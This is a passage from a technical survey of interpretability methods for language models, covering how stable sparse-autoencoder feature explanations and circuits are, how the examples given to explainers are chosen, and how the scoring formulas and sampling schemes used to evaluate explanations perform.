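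People compare architectures by their average scores, so averages are the fairer test. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across architectures, 0.57 to 0.71 across corpora, and −0.12 to 0.52 across draws. Architecture affected the average about as much as the corpus did, and much less than whatever differed between the draws.

The study also contains an accidental replication, which is stronger evidence for its conclusion than the shares are. Four of the Apertus experiments include a condition with the same SAE type, corpus and explainer, but the average simulation scores in those conditions were 0.53, 0.67, 0.49 and 0.51. The gap between 0.67 and 0.49 is too large to be due to chance in sampling about 250 features, and it is as large as the biggest gap between architectures. Perhaps the experiments differed in which features qualified. A reader who saw those two scores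 in separate papers would probably have attributed the gap to a better SAE.

Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They varied one factor at a time, so the design is only partly crossed, and they call the variance estimates approximate. They used one scorer and one layer of each model, and don't claim the result holds for others. Two explainers and four corpora are also very few for estimating how much explainers and corpora vary in general.

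### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers repeat an evaluation several times before interpreting it, changing one factor each time. They recommend starting with the draw, which takes the fewest resources to repeat. For Pythia, their five draws took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours. A score passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and its top-$k$ lift is at least 2. They describe passing as a minimum condition that doesn't by itself establish a score's validity.

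The ICC threshold is reasonable, but the lift threshold is very low. With 250 features, a lift of 2 means that two top-ten lists share 0.8 features on average. A study of the ten most interpretable features could therefore pass the check even if another draw would replace more than nine of them on average.

A score that fails can often be rescued by averaging. If one draw has an ICC of $\rho$, the average over $m$ independent draws has a reliability of

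$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For detection on Pythia, $\rho$ is 0.18, and averaging five draws brings it to 0.52. On Apertus, $\rho$ is 0.07, and reaching 0.5 would take 14 draws. Averaging more draws from the Pile reduces the noise from the draw but not the effect of using the Pile as the corpus.

The accompanying checklist asks papers to report:

- the corpus, with its size and domain
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
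- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The list should also include the scorer, since the study cites earlier work showing that the choice of scorer affects scores. It should include the make-up of the test set too, such as how many non-activating passages it contains and where they come from.

### Circuits found on resampled data

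Circuits, like explanations of single features, depend on a sample of inputs. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's parts that researchers think is responsible for some behavior. To find one, they replace the signal on each connection with the signal from an altered prompt, record how much the output changes, average the change over a dataset, and keep the connections with the largest effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tests how stable the resulting circuits are.

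The effect of a connection varied a lot from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effects was often about half their mean. Researchers normally use a fast approximation because exact effects take a lot of computation, and the standard deviation of the approximate effects often exceeded their mean.

Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits repeatedly on three tasks: naming the right person in a sentence about two people, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. They compared the circuits by the Jaccard index of their connections. The index averaged 0.56 when they resampled one dataset 100 times with replacement. It was 0.79 when they generated new datasets of the same kind and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

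Resampling looks worse than fresh data, which is strange because the two should give about the same overlap. Suppose a connection's effect varies between prompts with variance $\sigma^2$ and each dataset has $n$ prompts. The difference between the averages of two resampled datasets then has a variance of about $2\sigma^2/n$, as does the difference between the averages of two fresh datasets.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But a fresh dataset is also a new sample, and it has as much sampling noise if it is the same size. The detailed results point to differences between the datasets. In this table, error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole model.

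| Task and model | Overlap, resampled | Overlap, fresh | Error, resampled | Error, fresh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Naming, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Verbs, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Resampling a dataset shouldn't raise the error from 0.15 to 0.66, so the two procedures probably started from quite different data for the naming task. That can't fully explain the gap in overlap, because the overlaps also differ on the years task, where the errors are similar. The gap would also appear if the fresh datasets were larger, since four times as many prompts would halve the standard error of each average. The 0.56 and 0.79 therefore don't show that circuits change less with new data than with resampling.

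The instability is real, but measuring it by overlap makes small circuits look less stable than large ones. Many of these circuits had fewer than 30 connections, and some had fewer than ten. If two circuits of seven connections differ in one, their overlap is 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest. Only one of their eight combinations of task and model reached 0.8 under resampling, and that circuit seems to have consisted of a single connection.

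### Features on new kinds of text

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose SAE features on one dataset and then used them on another. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Gemma 2 9B to detect properties of text. On eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, probes built on SAE features often did worse than ordinary logistic regression probes on the layer's raw activity.

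One of the tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, with an explanation about mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most to the English version and not at all to the French one. "Mentions of living rooms" fits the English examples perfectly, and the explainer could not have known from those examples to add "in English".

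Kantamneni and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch. One feature separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUC of 0.99, but its explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors". They call this explanation incorrect, but it may well describe the passages it came from, if Italian names in that corpus appear mostly in lists of authors.

A property can also be common in one dataset for reasons that don't apply to others. A feature that responds mainly to periods and other punctuation distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a period and the human texts with a space. A final period therefore had high ecological validity, in Brunswik's sense, as a cue to machine authorship in that dataset, but it probably has very little elsewhere.

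Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract property, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They searched for SAE features of Gemma 2 that detect this in SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them. On SQuAD, the best features were right about 80% of the time, and a probe on the raw activations was right about 90% of the time. On other datasets, several features did well on equations with or without a missing variable, a few did well on another set of short passages, and results on yes/no questions were bad. The probe's results varied just as much, and it did badly on questions about celebrities' ages.

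When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a feature with over 80% accuracy every time. Good features for the other datasets therefore existed, but the search on SQuAD had picked different ones. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

Rewording the instructions around the SQuAD questions in five ways hardly affected the results. That matches the paraphrase row in van der Ben and colleagues' ICCs, although they reworded explanations instead of inputs. In both studies, a researcher who tested only rewording would have greatly overestimated robustness.

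### Four reasons for a change

An explanation or score can change with the corpus for at least four reasons, each of which has its own test and calls for a different response.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling noise | Run the procedure on two separate samples of one corpus | The two samples disagree as much as two corpora do |
| A feature specialized to one domain | Compare activations across corpora, and apply the home corpus's explanation elsewhere | The feature is rare or weak elsewhere, and the explanation still predicts when it activates |
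| Several meanings in one feature | Test each corpus's explanation on the other corpus, at similar activation strengths | Each explanation works only at home, and no equally specific one covers both |
| An SAE shaped by its training corpus | Train SAEs on different corpora and compare them on the same inputs | They differ more than SAEs that differ only in their random seed |

The test for **sampling noise** should come first, because the other tests need its result as a baseline. If a feature scores 0.8 on one half of Wikipedia and 0.4 on the other, sampling noise is enough to explain a score of 0.5 on GitHub code. More draws and more test passages reduce sampling noise but not the other three kinds of change.

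A feature can be specialized without any fault in the feature or its score. The living-room feature is specialized to English, and its explanation should say so. But a pipeline will also explain such a feature outside its domain. Van der Ben and colleagues counted a Pythia feature as active in a corpus if its activation exceeded 0.1 just once, so an explainer could receive a few faint activations from Wikipedia and produce a confident description of them. Comparing activation strengths across corpora would expose this problem without a language model.

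The BERT study found several meanings, at least on the surface. One way to test for this is to use the explanation from each corpus to predict activations in the other. If "attribution of statements" can't predict the Apertus feature's activations in code, and "assembly language" can't predict them on Wikipedia, neither explanation is the feature's general meaning. A broader description may still cover both, as with infections and computer viruses. It must also exclude text that doesn't activate the feature, since "text" would cover every activation in every corpus. The activations from the two corpora should be similar in strength, because otherwise the test may only be comparing strong activations with weak ones.

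**The SAE's own training corpus** affects which features it learns before anyone chooses a probe set, so its influence is easy to overlook. The activity that an SAE learns to rebuild depends on the text as well as the model. Suppose a network reads people's ages and birth years and uses the two numbers separately. In data collected in 2026, nearly everyone born in 1990 is 35 or 36, so the two numbers are correlated in the network's activity. An SAE might learn a feature for "born around 1990 and in their mid-thirties", although the network never combines the two. In data from 2006, people born in 1990 would be about 15, so the feature would no longer fit them even though the network was the same.

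*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim research report, compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with identical settings and 400 million tokens each. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers tried to rebuild the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activity after harmful requests and after harmless ones, using each SAE's features. They needed more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

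The researchers read the top examples of the most important features from both SAEs on the same chat data, so the probe set can't explain the difference. Two of the chat SAE's top three features activated at the end of harmful requests, and the third at the end of harmless ones. The Pile SAE's top feature often activated at the end of the assistant's replies, and its second on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The likely reason is that requests a chatbot would refuse are rare in the Pile, so an SAE with 32,768 features would improve little by using one for them.

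General measures of quality differed much less between the two SAEs. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the model's activations and the Pile SAE explained 75%. The training text mattered more than the version of the model, since an SAE trained on chat data with the base model reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE trained on the chat model.

The experiment does not compare SAEs trained from different random seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, trained on the same data from different random starting points, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs trained on different corpora would therefore differ in most of their features even if the corpora had no effect. A gap of more than 32 features to one is probably too large to be due to the seed, but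 the experiment used only one SAE per corpus, in one small model, so it can't establish how often such a gap would arise by chance.

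## Choosing the examples an explanation is written from

A feature may activate on thousands of inputs in a probe set, but an explainer reads a few dozen at most. Paulo and colleagues found that showing it more examples raised scores only slightly, so it matters more which ones it sees. The usual choice is the top examples, and there are several alternatives:

| Examples shown | Good evidence about | Tend to leave out |
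| --- | --- | --- |
| Top examples | the strongest activations | moderate and weak activations |
| Random activating examples | typical activations | rare contexts, even ones with strong activations |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | typical activations | rare contexts, slightly less often |
| Varied examples | the range of contexts | how common each context is |
| Examples from several corpora | patterns that those corpora share | other kinds of text |
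| Near misses | where the feature stops activating | contexts unlike the ones already known |

### The case for top examples

Templeton and colleagues defended the use of top examples on the grounds that strong activations fit the explanation better and affect the model more. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had earlier measured this fit in *Towards Monosemanticity* for an SAE feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic letters have their own character codes, so a program could label the tokens without human judgment. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5.

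An explainer given only top examples would probably write "Arabic script", which is right for nearly all the strong activations but only about a quarter of the faintest ones. That quarter is still about 190 times the overall rate of Arabic script, so the faint activations aren't pure noise. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each activation by its strength, most of the total came from Arabic text. This is good evidence for one feature, but they acknowledge that they picked the features they studied in this way because those features were easy to analyze.

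The claim about effects is easiest to defend for the single-layer model they studied, where a feature's effect on the scores of possible next tokens is roughly proportional to its activation. They concede that there is no conclusive argument for larger models.

Even if the argument holds for larger models, it doesn't justify using only the top ten examples. If an activation's importance is proportional to its strength, examples should be sampled in that proportion, so that an activation of 6 is twice as likely to be drawn as an activation of 3. For the invented feature with contexts A and B, about nine in ten examples drawn this way would come from B, which is almost absent from the top ten.

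The most practical argument is that features rarely activate. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 tokens would contain one activation on average and might contain none. To see ten activations, an explainer would have to read about 100,000 tokens of random text, the length of a novel. Many features are rarer still. In one SAE with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% activated no more than 200 times in ten million tokens, or at most once per 50,000 tokens.

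Showing an explainer random text is therefore hopeless, so it makes sense to discard the inputs that don't activate the feature. But the feature's rarity is no reason to rank the inputs that do. To find the top examples, the pipeline has already recorded every activation in the probe set, which would be about 1,000 in ten million tokens for the feature above. Drawing ten of those at random takes no more computing than picking the ten strongest.

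### Random and stratified examples

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples on more than 500 features: taking the top examples, sampling activating examples at random, and taking equal numbers from each tenth of the activations ranked by strength. They tested each explanation on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth, and 100 non-activating passages.

Explanations written from top examples scored lower on average in both fuzzing and detection. They were better at rejecting passages that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of the passages that do, especially weakly activating ones. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on top examples alone would not have shown this weakness. De Schamphelaere and colleagues similarly found, in a different model, that a scorer using explanations written from the top 16 passages in a corpus recognized 71% of activating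 test passages overall, but only 37% of those in the weakest of four activation bands.

Random and stratified examples gave very similar results because each tenth of the ranking holds the same number of activations. Taking the same number of examples from each tenth therefore gives a random sample that varies less by chance. With contexts A and B, ten random examples miss A 39% of the time, and one example from each tenth would miss it about 30% of the time. A researcher who wants more strong activations could divide the range by strength instead (0 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on), but the sample would then no longer show how common each level is.

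The averages hide large differences between features. Paulo and colleagues describe two features that went opposite ways:

| Feature | Examples | Explanation, shortened | Fuzzing | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buffers | Top | something that separates, shields or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffers | Whole range | buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
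| Food | Top | food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | words near prepositions, articles and words for quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The top examples for the first feature were all about one meaning of "buffer". The wider sample included the television show *Buffy*, which suggests that the feature responds partly to the spelling.

The food feature is harder to explain as a sampling problem. The explanation written from its top examples scored 0.89 on test passages of all strengths, so food must have been common throughout the range. The wider sample probably contained plenty of food too, and the explainer missed it. A representative sample helps only if the explainer can find the pattern in it, and a few strong examples may make the pattern easier to see.

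One way around this is to write an explanation from each kind of sample and keep the one that does better on new passages of all activation strengths. Generating both costs about twice as much, but Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million features costs only $200.

Which errors matter also depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher who wants to know everything a feature responds to should worry most about missed activations. Someone who wants to say "if the text is about food, this feature will probably activate" should worry more about an explanation that is too broad.

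### Varied examples

Top examples can also repeat each other. If the same legal notice appears on hundreds of websites and strongly activates a feature, copies of it could fill the whole list. De Schamphelaere and colleagues took at most one passage per document, which removes repetition within a document but wouldn't exclude a notice copied into many documents.

The problem is better studied in a neighboring field, where researchers explain a model's output by showing the training documents that most influenced it. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared ways of choosing up to 25 documents for each of 1,000 outputs. Each selection was judged by how well the combined effect of training on its documents could reproduce the effect of training on the output itself. Common strategies, such as taking the highest-ranked documents, often did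 worse than choosing at random.

They give two reasons why the highest-ranked documents can be a poor choice. These documents tend to be outliers that influence many different outputs, and they often contain the same information. Both problems have parallels in BERT, where one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. But a document's influence differs from a feature's activation, so the findings about documents are only a reason to suspect that a feature's top examples have the same problems.

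Asking for diversity directly can make the outlier problem worse, because the most unusual example is also the most different from the rest. Schoenegger and Roth instead use a measure of coverage. If $S$ is the set of chosen examples and $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity between examples $i$ and $j$, it is

$$F(S) = \sum_i \max_{j \in S} \mathrm{sim}(i, j)$$

Coverage is the sum, over all the candidates, of each one's similarity to the closest chosen example. Suppose the idiom feature activates on six passages about sport, three about business and one string of garbled characters. Each candidate has a similarity of 1 with itself, different passages on the same subject have 0.8, sport and business passages have 0.3, and the garbled string has 0 with everything else. A researcher who starts with a sport passage and then adds the most different candidate will add the garbled string, for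 a coverage of 5 + 0.9 + 1 = 6.9. Adding a business passage instead gives a higher coverage of 5 + 2.6 + 0 = 7.6.

Schoenegger and Roth combine coverage with influence and choose from the 100 most influential documents. For a feature, it would be better to choose from activating examples of all strengths, because varied examples from the top 100 would only show the variety among strong activations.

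De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested varied selection directly on SAE features. For each of 512 features, they had 64 generated texts and gave the same explainer 16 examples at a time, changing only which 16. In one selection, they used the generated texts with the highest activations. In two others, they repeatedly added the text most different from those already chosen, comparing the texts' words in one case and the model's internal activity in the other. For comparison, they also used the top 16 corpus passages.

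| Sixteen examples | Detection score | Activating passages recognized | Other passages rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top corpus passages | 0.81 | 71% | 91% |
| Strongest generated texts | 0.68 | 38% | 99% |
| Generated texts with varied words | 0.69 | 40% | 98% |
| Generated texts with varied activity | 0.69 | 40% | 98% |

The detection score here is the average of the two percentages. Choosing for variety raised it by about 0.01, no more than it changed when the researchers tested the corpus-based explanations on a second set of passages. The collection the examples came from mattered much more than the rule for choosing among them. The researchers suggest that all 64 texts for a feature may illustrate one aspect of it, in which case no way of choosing among them could show the rest.

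The corpus passages came from the same kind of source as the test passages and gave the explainer nearly twice as much text (about 1,021 tokens versus 545). The fairest comparison is therefore among the three selections of generated texts.

### Examples from several corpora

Examples from one corpus cannot reveal a meaning that appears only in another, so a researcher can show the explainer examples from each of several corpora. The researcher has to rank or sample them within each corpus, because pooling them first can leave one corpus with no examples in the selection, as the BERT study showed.

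Paulo and colleagues found that the corpus made little difference to scores. The median detection score was 0.76 with the Pile and 0.74 with RedPajama. Van der Ben and colleagues' results show that averages can stay steady even when individual features and their explanations change a lot.

Features are harder to explain when the examples come from a mix of corpora. For the Apertus feature that seemed to be about headings on the Pile and assembly language in code, an explainer given both kinds of example would have had to find a broader pattern or report that there was no common one. Either answer would have reflected the evidence better than a confident label based on one corpus.

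Taking the same number of examples from each corpus can also mislead, because a corpus where the feature activates only three times, and weakly, would get as much space as one where it activates strongly on every page. Showing the explainer how strong each activation is and how often the feature activates in each corpus would help.

### Near misses

Activating examples alone can't show which similar inputs fail to activate a feature. In Puri and colleagues' study, a feature that responded to "under someone's belt" was described as "belt", which fits every activating example. A sentence about a leather belt that didn't activate the feature would have shown that this description was too broad.

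Random non-activating passages rarely help, because most of them have nothing to do with the feature. If the word "belt" appears in one passage in 5,000, it has a 2% chance of appearing in at least one of 100 random passages. Paulo and colleagues make this point about testing explanations, but it applies equally to writing them. They suggest finding features whose directions are similar to that of the feature being explained, and using them to look for counterexamples.

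A near miss can be an input that falls just short of the feature's activation threshold, or one that resembles the activating inputs in meaning but leaves the feature at zero. The leather belt could be either. The first kind is easy to collect from a corpus, but collecting the second requires someone to decide what counts as similar.

Examples that a feature doesn't respond to helped in Gu and colleagues' bird experiment, but near misses help only near a boundary the researcher already suspects. If an idiom feature also responds to football results, testing it on sentences that nearly contain idioms won't show that.

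### Probing with short constructed contexts

A researcher can also write new inputs. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent, a language model that can run its own experiments, to explain SAE features. The agent starts with a proposed explanation and has a language model write some texts that should activate the feature and some closely related ones that shouldn't. If the results are bad, the agent revises the explanation or collects more evidence, for up to ten rounds.

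The agent can start from stored Neuronpedia examples or use what Liu and colleagues call short-context token probing. In the simplest version of this probing, each input is the marker that opens a text followed by one token. The agent tests 255,994 tokens, nearly the whole vocabulary of Gemma 2 2B, and records which ones activate the feature. It can then repeat the test with other words before the token.

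One feature in layer 18 seems to respond to expressions of location in many languages. Neuronpedia had 45 stored examples for it, in which the activating token was mostly the English word "the", so a researcher could easily have concluded that the feature responds to "the". The vocabulary scan found 22 tokens that activated it, none of which appeared in the stored examples. The strongest were "InThe", with an activation of 40.25, and "inthe", with 29. Others included the Italian "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel", which all mean "in the", and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew.

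The stored examples may fit this explanation too. If "the" usually followed "in" in those passages, the feature was responding to "in the" all along, and highlighting only "the" obscured this. This would be easy to check by looking at the preceding words.

Another feature didn't activate on any of the 255,994 tokens alone, so a researcher who scanned only single tokens might have called it dead. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated the feature, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature evidently depends on a combination of tokens, which scanning them one at a time couldn't have revealed.

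Liu and colleagues compared the two starting points on 100 features. Coverage is how often texts written to fit the explanation activate the feature, and rejection is how often closely related texts don't activate it. The input score is the harmonic mean of coverage and rejection, so it is low if either is low.

| Starting evidence | Coverage, first and final | Rejection, first and final | Input score, first and final |
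| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuronpedia examples | 83.8%, 91.6% | 80.4%, 91.2% | 82.1%, 91.4% |
| Short-context probing | 68.2%, 84.8% | 77.8%, 92.6% | 72.7%, 88.5% |

Probing produced worse first explanations, but revision removed most of the difference. The final scores are probably somewhat too high in both cases, because the agent keeps its best round and some rounds will score well by luck.

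The input score also can't detect activations that the explanation leaves out, because it tests only texts that fit the explanation or nearly fit it. A high score is evidence that inputs with the pattern activate the feature, but not that the feature activates only on those inputs. The most specific explanation for the location feature, Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", got 100% for both coverage and rejection, yet it leaves out "InThe", the strongest token in the scan, and every stored example with "the".

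Probing takes less computing than scanning a corpus when only a few features need explaining. Probing one feature takes about 0.6 million tokens on average, compared with 4.7 million for the text behind Neuronpedia's examples. Probing all 100 features took more, 8.8 million, because the agent repeated some scans for different features, while one pass through a corpus covers every feature.

### Whether constructed inputs belong to the target population

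If the target population is the training data or the messages that users send, most inputs in a vocabulary scan, such as the token "InThe" on its own, have a frequency close to zero. In Brunswik's terms, the scan is a systematic design.

Constructed inputs can still refute a general claim, such as that the feature activates only on "the", and suggest what to look for. A researcher who learns about "nella" from a scan can search Italian text for it and record the feature's activations in complete sentences, which do belong to the population.

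The vocabulary scan found 22 tokens that activate the feature, but it can't show how often each one appears in text. In English prose, "the" might account for nearly all of the feature's activations, and a description that leads with Italian would be a bad guide to what the feature does there. For a company with many Italian customers, leaving out the Italian would be a worse mistake than leading with it.

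Bricken and colleagues set a broader standard, wanting a description that makes sense on a diverse dataset, possibly including synthetic or unusual examples meant to test it. This is reasonable for someone studying the mechanism, who needs to know what the feature would do in rare situations. But a description could then fail on inputs that no user will ever send, so the researcher should say whether such failures count against it.

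Short inputs also miss features that need a longer context, such as one that activates on the fifth item of a list. When Paulo and colleagues lengthened their passages from 256 tokens to 1,024, the length the SAE was trained on, the share of features that never activated fell from 15% to 5%. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found a similar gap with generated texts of at most 64 tokens, which failed to activate 29% of features related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of features for topics.

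### Several descriptions for one feature

These methods usually produce one short explanation, however varied the examples. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) criticizes the underlying assumption that each neuron encodes a single concept, and introduces a method that can give a feature several descriptions. The paper scores these descriptions on overall quality and on how well they capture distinct concepts, and reports that they are more accurate than those from existing methods.

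For features like the one with contexts A and B, a list of contexts is clearly better than a single description, which would be either wrong about one context or too vague to be useful. The list could also include how common and how strong each context is: "context B, 91% of activations, average strength 4; context A, 9%, average strength 5". The percentages have to come from a random sample of activations, because nearly all of the top ten would come from context A. If there are several corpora, the list would need separate percentages for each.

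A longer list of descriptions always covers more examples, even if the descriptions are meaningless. In the BERT study, annotators reported a pattern about a third of the time when they read ten random sentences. An explainer that splits 40 examples into small groups will probably produce a description for most of the groups. Each description should therefore have to predict activations that the others miss, in passages the explainer hasn't seen.

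### Explanations without examples

Some features may not have a good description in terms of inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It activates where such words are likely to come next, so its effect on the output is easy to describe, but the pattern is hard to recognize from the preceding text. Choosing different input examples wouldn't help much to explain such a feature.

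Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert an SAE feature's direction into a language model's internal activity and train the model to write an explanation of the feature. Once trained, the model can explain a new feature without a corpus or top examples.

The choice of examples still affects the result, because the training explanations came from Neuronpedia, where other models had written them from top examples. Meng and colleagues also kept only features whose examples shared a coherent pattern that the explanation fit. On 1,000 new features that had passed a stricter version of this filter, the method's explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's 56% of the time in the layer where it worked best and about 25% of the time in the latest layer tested. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't show that an explanation is correct. The comparison could also count a better explanation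 as a mistake if the model correctly described a feature's moderate activations and Neuronpedia's explanation covered only the strongest ones.

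## Choosing the inputs an explanation is tested on

The explanation "activates on dogs" implies both that inputs that activate the feature show dogs and that inputs that show dogs activate the feature. A researcher can test the first claim on inputs selected by their activation, but has to test the second on inputs selected by what they show, without looking at the activations.

### A feature for black dogs

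Suppose a feature in an image network activates only on black dogs. A collection of 10,000 photographs includes 500 of dogs, and 100 of those show black dogs.

| | Feature activates | Feature doesn't activate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 100 | 400 |
| No dog | 0 | 9,500 |

Every photograph that activates the feature shows a dog, so the explanation "dog" scores perfectly on those photographs. But only 100 of the 500 dog photographs (20%) activate the feature, and nobody could learn this from the activating photographs alone.

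In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation, and precision is the share of fitting inputs that activate the feature. "Dog" therefore has a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. (Papers that treat the feature as a detector for the concept swap the two names, as Yan and colleagues' theorem on sampling error does.)

Adding random non-activating photographs barely helps, because few of them show a dog. A scorer using the explanation "dog" would accept all the activating photographs and reject 96% of the others, for an average accuracy of 98% across the two groups.

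*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature that Neuronpedia explained as being about web development instructions. Texts written to fit that explanation didn't activate the feature, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

### An audit of GPT-2's neurons

In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the precision and recall of explanations that Bills and colleagues had published for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers randomly picked 300 neurons from the about 1,700 whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. For recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the explanation.

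Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, although these explanations were among the top 0.6% by score. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

The simulation scores did not reveal this because they were calculated from only ten passages per neuron, five top examples and five random ones. The researchers give the hypothetical example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in one passage in 1,000, five random passages have a 0.5% chance of including it. The explanation would therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years.

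The audit counted any activation above zero. A higher threshold would probably have raised recall and lowered precision. Simulation scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the audit's combined measure of precision and recall. But the explanations for all 300 neurons had scored above 0.8, so this can't show whether an explanation that scores 0.8 is better than one that scores 0.2.

### Scores that can't detect a bad explanation

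*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* runs two sanity checks on the formulas used to score explanations. Both start with correct labels for which inputs contain a concept. The missing labels test deletes a random half of these labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds as many false labels as there are true ones, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

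For the black-dog feature, the results would be:

| Labels | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Intersection over union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half missing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 100 extra | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Recall doesn't account for the extra labels, nor precision for the missing ones. Accuracy hardly changes because most photographs neither show a black dog nor activate the feature. If the feature activated on one photograph in 10,000, the extra labels would lower accuracy by only 0.0001.

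The researchers ran both tests on neurons in image and language models and on simulated ideal neurons. A formula passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in every test. Only five of 18 formulas passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC, which van der Ben and colleagues used for detection, failed because extra labels lowered it for only 59% of the real neurons.

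A good formula also needs a suitable sample. Extra labels lowered the correlation for 99.9% of real neurons when the inputs were chosen at random, but for only 60% when 25 inputs were strongly activating and 25 were random. The small number of random inputs is probably part of the problem. If 1% of inputs have a false label, there is a 78% chance that 25 random inputs include none of them.

Passing is only a minimum requirement, but the formulas that passed also tended to do better on neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. Correlation averaged 0.88 on a scale where 1 means every correct explanation outscores every wrong one, while its top-and-random version averaged 0.66.

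### Weighting a small sample

The correlation over all inputs is therefore a good target, but somebody has to label the inputs. Earlier studies with paid raters usually asked them to judge whether an explanation matched a neuron's top images, which measures only recall. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to estimate the correlation over a whole set of ImageNet photographs. Having three people label every photograph would have cost about $600 per explanation.

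A small random sample doesn't work well for rare concepts. Twenty random photographs from the collection above have an 82% chance of including none that activate the feature. Importance sampling draws the informative inputs more often and then gives them less weight. If $p(x)$ is the chance of drawing input $x$ in a uniform sample and $q(x)$ is the chance the researcher actually gave it, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

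for any quantity $h$, as long as every input that matters has some chance of being drawn.

Suppose a researcher makes 100 draws from the 10,000 photographs, half from those that activate the feature and half from the rest. Each photograph has $p$ = 1/10,000.

| Group | Photographs | $q$ | Weight $p/q$ | Drawn | With a dog | Weighted dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activating | 100 | 1/200 | 0.02 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
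| Not activating | 9,900 | 1/19,800 | 1.98 | 50 | 2 | 3.96 |

The weighted total is 4.96 dogs in 100 draws, which correctly puts the share of the collection that shows a dog at about 5%. The estimated precision of "dog" is 1.00/4.96, or 20%, which is also correct. Without the weights, precision would seem to be 96%, because 50 of the 52 dogs drawn are in activating photographs.

The weights remove the bias, but the estimate still depends heavily on the two photographs of dogs that didn't activate the feature. If the researcher had drawn only one such photograph, the estimate would have been 34%. There was a 13% chance of drawing none, which would have made the estimate 100%. Knowing in advance which photographs probably show dogs would help.

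Oikarinen and colleagues got such guesses from SigLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image. They drew each image with a probability roughly proportional to the size of

$$\bar{a}_i \times \bar{c}_i$$

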